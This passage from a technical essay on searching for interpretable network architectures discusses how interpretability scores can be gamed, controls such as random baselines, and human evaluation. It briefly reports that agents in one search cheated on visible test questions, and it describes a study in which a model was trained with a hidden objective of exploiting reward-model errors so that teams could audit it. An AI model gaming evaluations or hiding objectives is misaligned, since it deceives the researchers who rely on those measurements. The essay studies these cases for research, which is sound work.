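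A search under this limit could try sparse models with *M* = 4. Korznikov and colleagues trained four of them but have not published the models' AutoInterp scores. Their formula predicts a loss of about 1.51 at *K* = 64 and 1.56 at *K* = 8, which is 3% and 6% above the dense model's loss. Allowing at most a 2% increase in loss would exclude all four models, and allowing 5% would keep those with *K* = 64 and *K* = 32, although the formula's errors are large enough to change which models qualify.

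Researchers could treat size as a third objective instead of a limit. All four models would then be on the front, because each of the two smaller models beats everything larger on size. The search would eliminate none of them, and someone would still have to decide how much memory a readable neuron is worth. A model used only for research may not need such a tight size limit.

### Agents and larger models

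Newer searches use language-model agents in place of random mutation. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems. In one, AIRA-Compose, 11 agents have 24 hours to arrange standard building blocks, including attention layers and Mamba layers (which keep a running summary of the text). The agents test candidates with millions of parameters, and the best designs are then enlarged to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. This produced 14 architectures that consistently outperformed Llama 3.2, a language-model design from Meta, at 1 billion parameters. The best improved accuracy on standard tasks by 3.8%.

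*Composer* (Acun et al., 2026) searched for hybrid designs at small scale and then enlarged them, achieving lower loss than Llama 3.2 at sizes from 350 million to 8 billion parameters. An interpretability search could use the same rules for enlarging a design. But these results concern performance, so researchers would have to measure AutoInterp again at each size.

Pepe and colleagues' other system, AIRA-Design, gives agents more freedom. Its 20 agents write new attention mechanisms and training scripts, and on two tasks with long texts their designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results. Such an agent might invent a more readable kind of layer that no list of settings would include, but it might also replace the MLP with something that has no neurons, which would leave AutoInterp with nothing to compare. One solution is to let agents rewrite the attention step and the connections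 between layers but require every design to keep an MLP with ReLU neurons. That would rule out some promising ideas, including bilinear layers, but the scores would mean roughly the same thing for every candidate.

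## When does a score reward the wrong property?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An architecture search that optimizes an interpretability score makes that score a target. A high AutoInterp score may usually go with readable neurons in networks trained for other reasons, but the link may be much weaker in networks selected for their high scores.

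A score can reward the wrong property for several reasons, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix the others. The score may depend more on the text than on anything the network learned. A useless network may get a perfect score. A network's complexity may be in a part that nobody measures. Because every measurement contains error, the winner of a search is usually a design whose errors happened to favour it.

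### Untrained transformers can score well

An interpretability score should be lower for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this on the Pythia language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of each trained model and of four altered versions:

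- the model as it was before any training
- a model with random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- a model with random weights everywhere except in the token embeddings
- a control with the trained weights, but with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token appears

For each SAE, a language model described 100 features, and the researchers tested the descriptions by fuzzing, the task with highlighted tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three random ones overlapped, and only the control scored about as low as guessing.

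The control suggests an explanation. In every other version, a given token always enters the network as the same vector. Random weights scramble that vector the same way each time, so an SAE can still find a direction that represents the token. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, for example, one feature in layer 12 is active on the word "trainers" in both a text about a tennis club and one about Asics shoes. It is easy to predict where such a feature will be active, but the network didn't have to learn anything to produce it.

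The algebra is simple for a single layer without an activation function. Suppose the input *x* is a mixture of a few active features, so that *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of mostly zeros and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. Multiplying by random weights *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions are now the columns of *WD*, but the same few features are active. Heap and colleagues also found that the outputs of a random MLP were fairly sparse even when its inputs were plain noise. They did not determine how much each effect contributes.

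They had expected the features of random networks to be simpler, and tested this by measuring how a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. If a share $p_i$ of the activity falls on token *i*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. The trained Pythia-6.9B also had features with both high entropy and a high fuzzing score, so they responded to many different tokens in a pattern that the description captured.

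Entropy by itself would be a bad objective. The control had consistently high entropy because its features responded to noise. A search would have to reward entropy only in features whose descriptions also work. Even then, a feature that responds to many unrelated tokens might score well if its description simply listed them.

### How far does the random-transformer result reach?

Heap and colleagues call the usual scores useful but insufficient, and they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They also mention, as a possible defence of the scores, that a random network does carry the structure of its input forward, and that an SAE may correctly describe this basic computation. If so, the description is accurate but shows nothing about what the network learned.

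Earlier studies had found clearer differences. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In 2024, another group found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text differs from chess because a rare word is often a meaningful concept, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. They also report that the random versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, and that the gap between trained and random models narrowed as models got larger. This is somewhat reassuring for a search over small transformers, although many of the models it would train are smaller than even Pythia-70M.

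The result applies less directly to AutoInterp on neurons. Korznikov and colleagues scored neurons, not SAE features, and all four of their models were trained. Some neurons in their sparse model respond to a single token, such as "for" or "something", but others respond to planning verbs or to the moral at the end of a story. Token detectors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.866 and 0.605. Measuring how much they explain would require scoring an untrained transformer with the same TopK step.

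A limit on loss stops a search from returning an untrained network, but a design could still improve its score by having more neurons that each respond to one token and fewer that combine information. This design might predict as well as one with fewer single-token neurons if its attention heads did the more complicated work, which AutoInterp on MLP neurons does not measure.

A worse SAE can also get about the same automated score as a better one. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained small SAEs with twice as many features as the residual stream has dimensions and four features active at a time. Their usual SAEs had 64 times as many features as dimensions, with 32 active. The small SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their features' automated scores were about the same. A search that used only the automated score would therefore not favor the SAE that represents more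 of the network.

### A perfect score from dead units

Sometimes a network that does nothing useful satisfies a score completely. For example, some XNAS networks were highly introspectable but predicted no better than chance. Carmichael and colleagues excluded them from the hypervolume, but NSGA-II selects by dominance. If a network at chance accuracy has the highest introspectability in the population, no other network dominates it, and the search keeps it as a parent. Requiring a minimum accuracy for parents would have prevented this.

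Oskin found a subtler case, in which the useless parts were inside a working language model. He builds transformers from units he calls legible because each has a fixed logical form. These units replace ordinary MLP neurons and combine pairs of detector values, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes *ab*, which is high when both detectors are on, and another computes *a*(1 − *b*), which is high when only the first is on. The attention heads use a similar construction, which he introduced in a companion paper, *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026).

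A detector that hovers around 0.5 is hard to read, so the training loss includes a "crispness" penalty, the average of *v*(1 − *v*) over a detector's values *v*. The quantity is 0.25 when *v* is 0.5 and 0 when *v* is 0 or 1. To see what the penalty rewards, write μ for the mean of *v* and use the fact that the average of *v*² is the variance plus μ²:

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu - (\text{var} + \mu^2) = \mu(1-\mu) - \text{var}$$

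A detector that is 0 on half of all tokens and 1 on the other half has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A detector that is stuck at 1 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0, so its penalty is 0 − 0 = 0. Both get a perfect score, although the first may carry useful information about the text and the second carries none.

The dead detector is often the easier way to reach zero in training. The network can ignore any unit's output, so a crisp detector need not be useful. A detector that settles near 0 or 1 also tends to stay there, because the function that keeps its values between 0 and 1 is almost flat at both ends, so further training barely changes them.

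Oskin calls a detector selective if it is both crisp, with more than half of its values within 0.1 of 0 or 1, and responsive to its input, with a variance of at least 0.003. With the penalty on the MLP detectors of a 125-million-parameter model, only 2% of them were selective, and most were stuck. The penalty also lowered the selective share in the attention heads from 27% to 20% and made the model predict worse. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 240, compared with 153 without the MLP penalty.

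### Adding a variance floor

The identity also suggests a remedy. Oskin added a second penalty for detectors whose variance is too low:

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{var}}{0.003}\right)$$

It is zero for any detector with variance of at least 0.003 and rises to 1 for a detector that never changes. The table below shows both penalties, before weighting, for five hypothetical detectors.

| Detector | Mean | Variance | Crispness penalty | Variance penalty |
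|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on half of all tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 on 1% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 on 0.1% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.67 |

With the floor in place, the selective share rose from 2% to 25% in the MLPs and from 20% to 45% in the attention heads, and LAMBADA perplexity fell from 240 to 144. In a later version, where each MLP unit also learns how much to behave like an ordinary neuron, the selective share reached 78% in the MLPs and 50% in the attention heads. Each result comes from a single training run.

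The score also penalises a crisp detector that is active on fewer than about 0.3% of tokens, even if it works perfectly, as the last row of the table shows. In the sparse transformer of Korznikov and colleagues, 8 of 8,192 neurons are active per token, so the average neuron is active on about 0.1% of tokens. The 0.3% threshold wouldn't apply directly to these neurons, because their values aren't limited to between 0 and 1. But a search that used a similar penalty without adjusting it could discard the specialised neurons it was meant to find.

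A limit on loss would not have caught every collapse. When Oskin applied the floor only to the attention heads, the model recovered most of the lost quality, but only 8% of its MLP detectors were selective. A search would have measured reasonably good predictions and a good crispness score, even though most of the model's MLP units had dead or indecisive detectors.

The floor also created a new target, because training pushes variance only as far as the threshold. Many detectors end up just above it, so a small drift can drop many of them below, and the selective share can swing by tens of percentage points between two snapshots of the same training run. Oskin therefore reports the selective share only at the end of training, alongside a more stable measure, the average share of values near 0 or 1.

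Oskin's 78% is also weaker evidence than a result from an independently chosen measure would be, because the training loss rewards the same two properties that the measure tests. When he checked which words each MLP unit makes more likely, he could name a category for only 38.7% of the units. He interprets the gap as the difference between detecting something cleanly and having a meaning that can be put into words. The lower figure seems more relevant to someone who wants to understand the model.

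### Features that SoLU hid

A network can also become more readable in the place researchers examine while the difficult features move elsewhere. The classic case is SoLU, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. In *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), they replaced the usual activation function in the MLP with

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

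Each neuron's input is multiplied by a fraction. The fraction is close to 1 for a neuron whose input is much larger than the rest, and small for the other neurons, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature spread over many neurons therefore shrinks much more than one with its own neuron, which the researchers hoped would discourage superposition.

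By itself, SoLU made neurons seem much more readable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a normalisation step that shifts and rescales the activation function's output to a standard size. Performance recovered fully, and the neurons still looked readable.

To measure the benefit, three of the researchers looked at the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Without knowing which model a neuron came from, they spent a minute or two on each and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, it rose from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons per model, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

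Elhage and colleagues suspected that the normalisation step undid part of what SoLU had done. Take two inputs to a layer of four neurons, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0):

| Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the largest value in the first row is ten times the largest in the second, so someone who looks only at strong activations would probably miss the second pattern. Normalisation then gives both vectors the same length, so the rest of the network can use the second pattern as easily as the first. The researchers had been inspecting activations before normalisation.

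They looked for evidence of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the normalisation. Among weak activations, examples unrelated to left or right were much more common after the normalisation. He knew which examples came from before and which from after, and he did this for only one neuron, but the pattern matches what the theory predicts.

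Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, at least "once one begins trying to optimize for large activations to be monosemantic", which is an example of Goodhart's law.

An automated search would probably have made the same choice as the researchers. SoLU with normalisation predicts better than SoLU without it, and its neurons look about as good on a test of strong activations. On a Pareto front with those two objectives, the normalised version would dominate even though it hides features, and the search would discard the version that is readable but predicts worse.

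TopK prevents later steps from amplifying weak activations, because it sets them to exactly zero. The network can still use superposition in the residual stream or the attention heads. A search can readily find such places to hide computation when it scores a model's predictions and its description separately. One example is HingeEBM, a regression model that contains a second model not shown in its printed equation.

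### Raising introspectability without changing the output

XNAS's score has a cruder version of the same problem. Carmichael and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to a network could raise its introspectability without changing its predictions, by adding useless blocks after the output and a connection that bypasses them. This works because the score includes units that don't affect the predictions.

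Suppose a network with two neurons has average activations of (1, 0.8) for cats and (0.8, 1) for dogs. The cosine distance between them is

$$1 - \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 1}{1^2 + 0.8^2} = 1 - \frac{1.6}{1.64} \approx 0.024$$

Now add two units whose average activations are (10, 0) for cats and (0, 10) for dogs, and send their output nowhere. The vectors become (1, 0.8, 10, 0) and (0.8, 1, 0, 10), and the distance is

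$$1 - \frac{1.6}{101.64} \approx 0.984$$

Introspectability has risen from almost the minimum to nearly 1 without any change in how the network tells cats from dogs. A block after the output could easily produce the extra units by multiplying each class's predicted probability by ten, which gives these averages if the network is always right and fully confident.

XNAS could not have found this trick, because it changes only the cells inside the network, not the output. But its cells can contain dead ends, where a convolution feeds a node whose outgoing connections all pass nothing on. If the score counts the activations of such a branch, a search could select the branch for differences between classes that the network never uses. A broader search space, or an agent that can rewrite the code, offers many more opportunities of this kind.

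Counting only units that affect the output would prevent the simplest tricks, but a designer could still give the extra units large activations and a tiny effect on the output. Cosine distance would then depend mostly on those units. Weighting each unit by how much removing it changes the output would be more robust, but it would require running the network many more times.

### The luckiest candidate

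Even a score that measures exactly the right property will be too high for the winner of a search. The 95% interval for the sparse transformer's AutoInterp score, 0.82 to 0.91, implies a standard error of about 0.023, the typical difference between the score from 100 sampled neurons and the score from all of them.

Suppose a search tests 100 designs that are all equally interpretable. Their measured scores will still differ, and the search will pick the highest. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 100 errors is on average about 2.5 standard errors above zero:

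$$2.5 \times 0.023 \approx 0.058$$

The search would show an improvement of 0.058 over the average design even though all the designs were equally good. With 400 such designs, the figure would be about 0.068.

Real designs differ in their true scores, and the more they differ, the less luck matters. The table below assumes 100 designs whose true scores also follow a normal distribution, and it keeps the standard error at 0.023.

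| Typical spread of true scores | Winner's measured lead over the average | Winner's true lead | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| 0.05 | 0.138 | 0.114 | 0.024 |

Most of the winner's lead is real when the true spread is 0.05, but more than four-fifths of it is luck when the spread is 0.01, although the measured lead of 0.063 in that case would look like a modest success. Searches often start with very different designs and end with variations on a few good ones, so luck probably matters more in later generations.

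The standard error of 0.023 covers only the sampling of neurons, but a design's true score also varies between training runs. If that variation were equally large and independent, the combined standard error would be about 0.033, and the best of 100 equally good designs would appear 0.082 better than average. Testing more neurons reduces only the sampling error.

XNAS makes the problem worse because it never evaluates the same encoded design twice, so a network with a lucky first score keeps it for the rest of the search and can keep producing offspring. Carmichael and colleagues saw signs of luck in the comparison search that optimised accuracy alone, where the most introspectable networks tended to lie outside the 95% interval for their generation. They call these networks "fluke solutions" and believe that the two-objective search finds highly introspectable networks more reliably.

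XNAS may have trained some identical networks more than once, because different encodings can describe the same cell and XNAS didn't filter out these duplicates. If so, the differences between those networks' scores would show how much introspectability varies from run to run.

### Can an imperfect score still help?

An imperfect score can still be useful. Elhage and colleagues considered SoLU "a net win" because they understood many more neurons than before, including some in the first MLP layer, where they had previously made almost no progress. That judgement is fair for researchers who want to explore a network, but it would be harder to defend for someone who needs to rule out hidden mechanisms, since SoLU may make the remaining features harder to find.

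Whether a score helps also depends on how hard the search pushes it. Imagine 1,000 designs, of which 990 are ordinary. Their true interpretability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score measures it exactly. The other ten are degenerate. Their true interpretability is 0, but they score higher than all the ordinary designs. The average true interpretability of the designs a search keeps is then:

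| Designs kept | Average true interpretability |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Top 500 | 0.74 |
| Top 100 | 0.86 |
| Top 20 | 0.50 |
| Top 10 | 0 |

Keeping the top 100 works well, even though ten of them are degenerate. Keeping the top 20 is no better than choosing at random, and keeping the top ten is the worst possible choice. Scores still rise as fewer are kept, so a researcher who looked only at scores would miss the decline.

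Repeating mild selection can have the same effect as selecting strongly once. Suppose a search keeps the better half of its population each generation and makes one close copy of each survivor. If 1% of the designs are degenerate and always score well, their share doubles every generation and passes 60% after six. Mutation would slow this by breaking some of the copies. A single random sample avoids this repeated selection, which is another reason to compare an evolutionary search with random sampling.

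Mild selection is therefore safest when degenerate designs are rare, the search space offers few ways to produce them, and the true differences are large compared with the measurement error. A search over MLP width and the number of active neurons meets these conditions reasonably well, because the difference between TopK and dense models is large and the two settings offer few ways to game the score. A search in which an agent can write arbitrary code and use thousands of attempts to raise the score by another 0.01 meets none of these conditions.

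Training a network on a score usually optimizes the score more strongly than using it only to choose between designs, so the weights are more likely to adapt to the score's flaws. A search that tests 400 designs has 400 chances to find one that scores well because of a flaw, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight at every step to improve the score, as it did with Oskin's crispness penalty. The networks that XNAS retrained with introspectability in the loss may therefore deserve more suspicion than those it only selected, even though the retrained networks scored higher.

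Optimising a score less hard doesn't help if the score never tracked interpretability, or if an ordinary design choice already separates the two. The SoLU researchers had the second problem without running a search. They tried one activation function and added a normalisation step to recover performance. In the resulting network, the strongest activations made the rest look more interpretable than they were.

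## What would show that a found architecture is easier to interpret?

Suppose a search returns a transformer with an AutoInterp score of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary one. The gap might mean that its neurons are more readable, or it might come from luck, the sampled text, the size of the network or the biases of the language model that did the scoring. No single test can rule out all of these other explanations. Some tests need only more computing, while others require people to spend days or weeks with the models. It makes sense to run the automated tests first, because a design that fails them isn't worth a human study.

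### Controls that need only computing

A useful control is to score an untrained copy of the winning design, with random weights, in the same way. Random transformers can get respectable automated scores, so the important number is how much training raises the score. Suppose the winner scores 0.80 before training and 0.90 after, while the ordinary transformer scores 0.50 before and 0.60 after. Training raised both scores by 0.10, so the gap of 0.30 between them existed before training.

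This control is especially important for TopK networks. An untrained TopK neuron is inactive on most tokens, and if it responds to only one or two words, a short description will predict its activity well. Korznikov and colleagues report no AutoInterp score for an untrained model, though they did use random baselines in their compression experiment. In that experiment, each dense neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of the sparse neurons it had absorbed, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

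Researchers also need to compare the found architecture with reference models of equal loss and equal size, so that neither weaker learning nor extra neurons can explain a difference in interpretability. One reference model can rarely match it on loss, parameters and computation at once, so they usually need several.

Another useful check is whether changing the training would work as well as changing the architecture. Carmichael and colleagues ran a version of this check for XNAS by adding introspectability to the training loss and leaving out the two-objective search. This slowed training so much that they could evaluate fewer networks. The new loss was still enough to roughly match the full search's highest introspectability on MNIST (0.384 compared with 0.390) and ImageNet-16-120 (0.318 compared with 0.317), but the result was clearly lower on CIFAR-10 (0.331 compared with 0.552). The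 hypervolume was lower than the full search's on all three datasets.

Retraining the winner and the reference models with several random seeds shows whether the gap between them comes from the design or from one lucky run. All of these models need the same training recipe, because differences in training could produce a gap that has nothing to do with the designs. Gao and colleagues, for example, mention that they ran many of their experiments with slightly different settings at different times, which is normal in exploratory research but makes numbers from different plots hard to compare.

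### Random search with the same budget

The controls so far test the winning design. Testing the search itself requires comparing it with random sampling from the same space.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) found that random search is a strong baseline. With early stopping for weak candidates, it did at least as well as ENAS, then a leading method, on two standard benchmarks. They also checked which recent papers others could reproduce. None of the methods with released code came with the random seeds needed for an exact repeat, and all but two of the methods reported only the best architecture found, presumably from a single run.

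For the search over small transformers in the previous section, an equal budget would mean 400 random designs, trained for the same share of the schedule and scored with the same number of language-model calls. The best ten would then be fully retrained and rescored, as the evolutionary search's finalists were. Without that step the comparison would be unfair, because a random search also picks designs with lucky scores.

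A single run of each method can't show whether evolutionary search beats random search. If the methods were equally good and researchers ran each three times, every run of one method would beat every run of the other in 2 of 20 possible orderings, or 10% of the time. With four runs each, this would happen in 2 of 70 orderings, or about 3% of the time. A result at the 5% level therefore needs at least four runs of each method, and with only four, every run of one must beat every run of the other. Eight searches of this size would take as much training as roughly 1,000 full runs, so researchers might prefer smaller searches of 100 designs.

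There is some reason to expect random sampling to do about as well as XNAS's evolutionary search. Carmichael and colleagues traced the ancestry of XNAS's best networks and found that being on the Pareto front was only "mildly heritable". Evolution has less of an advantage over random sampling when good designs often produce mediocre children. If random sampling did as well, the winning design could still be easier to interpret, but the researchers could no longer claim that finding it required a clever search.

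### Scores and data that the search never used

A design can also win because it suits the particular test. The weakest safeguard is to rescore it on new passages of text, which shows only that the descriptions aren't tied to the old ones. Using another language model as the reader guards against the first model's quirks, unless both models share them. It is better still to use a different kind of score. For example, if a search optimises AutoInterp on MLP neurons, researchers could check the result by measuring circuit size or using intruder detection.

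AGENTIC-IMODELS, the agent-driven search for regression models, went furthest in this direction. Singh and colleagues held back most of the questions and also tested the 103 models from one run on 16 datasets that the agents had never used. The evolved models still offered the best compromises between prediction and interpretability. The reader answered 69% of the held-out questions correctly for one of them, SmartAdditive, compared with 49% for an established model of a similar type, and SmartAdditive's predictions remained competitive. Scores from another reader, Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated with the original ones at 0.85. These tests don't show whether people can read the models, but they make it less likely that the results come from overfitting to one dataset or one reader.

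Held-out tests work only if they stay hidden. Some agents cheated on the visible questions, so Singh and colleagues suggest that future searches provide access to the tests only through an interface that never reveals the questions. Researchers should also choose the final tests before the search starts. Otherwise they may unintentionally pick tests that happen to favor the winning model.

Changing a neuron and observing the output is another good check, because AutoInterp does not measure how neurons affect predictions. Korznikov and colleagues set the activation of the hunger neuron in their circuit for "eat" to minus five times its value. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, while those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" rose. This supports their interpretation of the neuron, but they tested only one neuron in one sentence and did not run the same check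 on a dense model. A comparison would need a random sample of neurons from each architecture, with the expected effect of changing each neuron written down beforehand.

New data can also show where a description stops being true. Gao and colleagues checked whether the parts of their string-closing circuit had the same meaning across all the code in their training data. Some did, but others also responded to things outside the task. A circuit can therefore be easy to interpret on the examples chosen to study it even if its parts have other functions in other code.

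### Models whose mechanism is known

All of these scores measure agreement between an explanation and a network, but nobody knows the correct explanation. Researchers can avoid this problem by building networks that run an algorithm they chose.

*Tracr* (2023), by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, compiles programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention and MLP layers. The resulting model's mechanism is known exactly, but its weights look very different from trained ones. For *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta and colleagues instead trained transformers to follow a given circuit, so the mechanism is still known and the weights look more natural.

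Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show a use for such models. They wanted to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what that algorithm is. The networks' task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and hard-coded each as a transformer. They then made 100 variants of each transformer using a technique from Gupta and colleagues. The variants had different architectures and weights but the same algorithm.

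Their measure, congruity, compares two networks over *n* rounds. In each round, and for each of the two networks, the program asks whether a variant of that network resembles it at least as closely as the other network does. Two networks are close if a linear transformation can turn the activations of one into those of the other. If *s* is the number of times the answer is yes, out of 2*n*, then

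$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If two networks use different algorithms, each should always resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other network, which gives *s* = 2*n* and a congruity of 0. If they use the same algorithm, the other network should be closer about half the time, which gives *s* = *n* and a congruity of 1. The measure passed its test, as congruity was high for networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting.

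Sun and Toneva then applied it to ordinary language models on a task that requires identifying who received something in a sentence. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, although two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high values. The method could be useful after a search, to check whether an enlarged version of the winning design still solves a task the same way as the small version people studied.

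*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, measures how well different methods find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, and how well they find where the model stores a particular variable. It mainly uses language models trained in the ordinary way, so the full correct answer is unknown for most of its tests. SAE features did no better than plain neurons at locating variables, which is a reason for caution about using them to compare architectures in a search.

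These benchmarks validate a measuring tool only on the architectures they contain. A circuit-finding method that works on a standard compiled transformer may still fail on a design with an unusual attention step. Researchers could partly address this by training the new architecture to follow known algorithms, as Gupta and colleagues did with standard transformers. They could then give readers networks of both designs, each running one of the six algorithms, and ask which algorithm each network runs. Random guesses would be right one time in six. If readers did better with the new design, it would be easier to read when running those algorithms, though it might still learn something far messier from ordinary text.

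Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformer falls between these cases. Its units are known, but nobody designed the algorithm they carry out, so there is no known answer to check an explanation against.

It also helps to test for a mechanism known to be absent, as Drori did with his nonsense task. A comparison of architectures should include such tasks for every design, since one design might make false circuits easier to find. For behaviour learned through ordinary training, Gao and colleagues think full confidence in a circuit would require some form of causal scrubbing. Researchers do this by replacing each activation that the explanation treats as irrelevant with one from a different input and checking that the behaviour persists.

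### People as the judges

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation:

- **Functionally grounded:** no people take part, and a computable proxy stands in for interpretability.
- **Human-grounded:** people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation.
- **Application-grounded:** people do the real task that the model or explanation is meant to help with, preferably as experts in it.

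AutoInterp, circuit size and introspectability are all functionally grounded measures, meaning that they use a proxy for interpretability instead of experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered such proxies reasonable once human experiments had validated the type of model. Searches over new architectures use the proxy before anyone has tested those designs with people.

The best precedent for using people to compare how interpretable architectures are comes from vision. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units from nine image models. For each unit, participants saw some images that activated it strongly and some that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Across more than 120,000 responses, none of the newer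 models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014. Larger models, larger datasets, newer architectures and different training methods all failed to help.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a search for accuracy will also produce readable networks. It is weaker evidence about searches that aim at interpretability, because none of the differences the study compared came from such a search. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that interpretability will have to be a design goal. The nine models also differed in several ways at once, so the study couldn't isolate the effect of one architectural choice. And it tested single units, on the assumption that a model stores its features in them, so a model with well-organised features spread over many units would do badly.

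The same experiment would work for small transformers, with passages of text in place of images. People's answers would show whether AutoInterp's ranking of two designs holds for human readers, but not whether people understand the models. Asking readers to predict a model's outputs, with and without an explanation, would come closer to testing their understanding.

The people who interpret the neurons should not be the ones who built the architecture, and they shouldn't know which design they are looking at. Korznikov and colleagues labelled their 20 sample neurons themselves. They labelled one neuron in the fourth layer as responding to the colon or dash just before a surprising object, as in "they saw something beautiful - a rainbow". That label fits the strongest activations, but the weakest examples they show, at about a tenth of the peak, include "that" in "she heard that her older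 brother" and "It" in "It was foolish". An outsider might call this neuron less specific than its label suggests, or might reasonably decide that such weak activity doesn't matter. A study needs a rule for how to treat weak activations before anyone looks at the neurons.

### How many judgements are enough?

Suppose readers predict the ordinary transformer's behaviour correctly 60% of the time and the new one's 70% of the time. How many judgements would a study need to detect this? Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If all the judgements are independent, the number needed for each architecture is

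$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Here that gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24 + 0.21)}{0.01} \approx 353$$

or about 700 judgements for the pair. A smaller difference needs far more. Telling 60% from 65% takes about 1,470 judgements per architecture.

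Judgements are rarely independent, because one reader usually makes many of them, and some readers are better than others. If each reader makes *m* judgements, the total has to grow by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where ρ measures how alike one reader's results are, from 0 for no more alike than those of different readers to 1 for identical. With 20 judgements per reader and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The study then needs about 1,020 judgements per architecture, from a little over 50 readers. Several readers judging the same neuron creates the same problem, because some neurons are easier than others. Having every reader judge both architectures helps, since each reader's skill then affects both sides of the comparison.

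Training runs are probably the most neglected source of dependence between judgements. All judgements of one trained network share its random seed, but the claim is about the design. Suppose readers' true accuracy varies from one training run to the next with a standard deviation of just under 7 percentage points, which corresponds to ρ = 0.02. With *k* trained copies, the judgements are then worth at most *k*/0.02 independent ones, however many readers take part. Three copies are worth at most 150. Reaching the equivalent of 353 independent judgements takes at least eight copies per architecture, and with eight it takes nearly 3,000 judgements. With 20 copies, it takes only 27 judgements of each, or 540 in total. For models this small, training more copies is likely to be cheaper than recruiting more readers.

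### Finding a planted flaw

The strongest evidence would be that people do a useful task better or faster with the new architecture. Researchers can measure this by planting a flaw for people to find, because they then know the right answer.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a large language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained the model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the systems that score AI answers, and asked four teams to investigate without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. The result shows that access helps, but the successful teams could search the training data as well as look inside the model, so their success doesn't measure how readable the network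 was.

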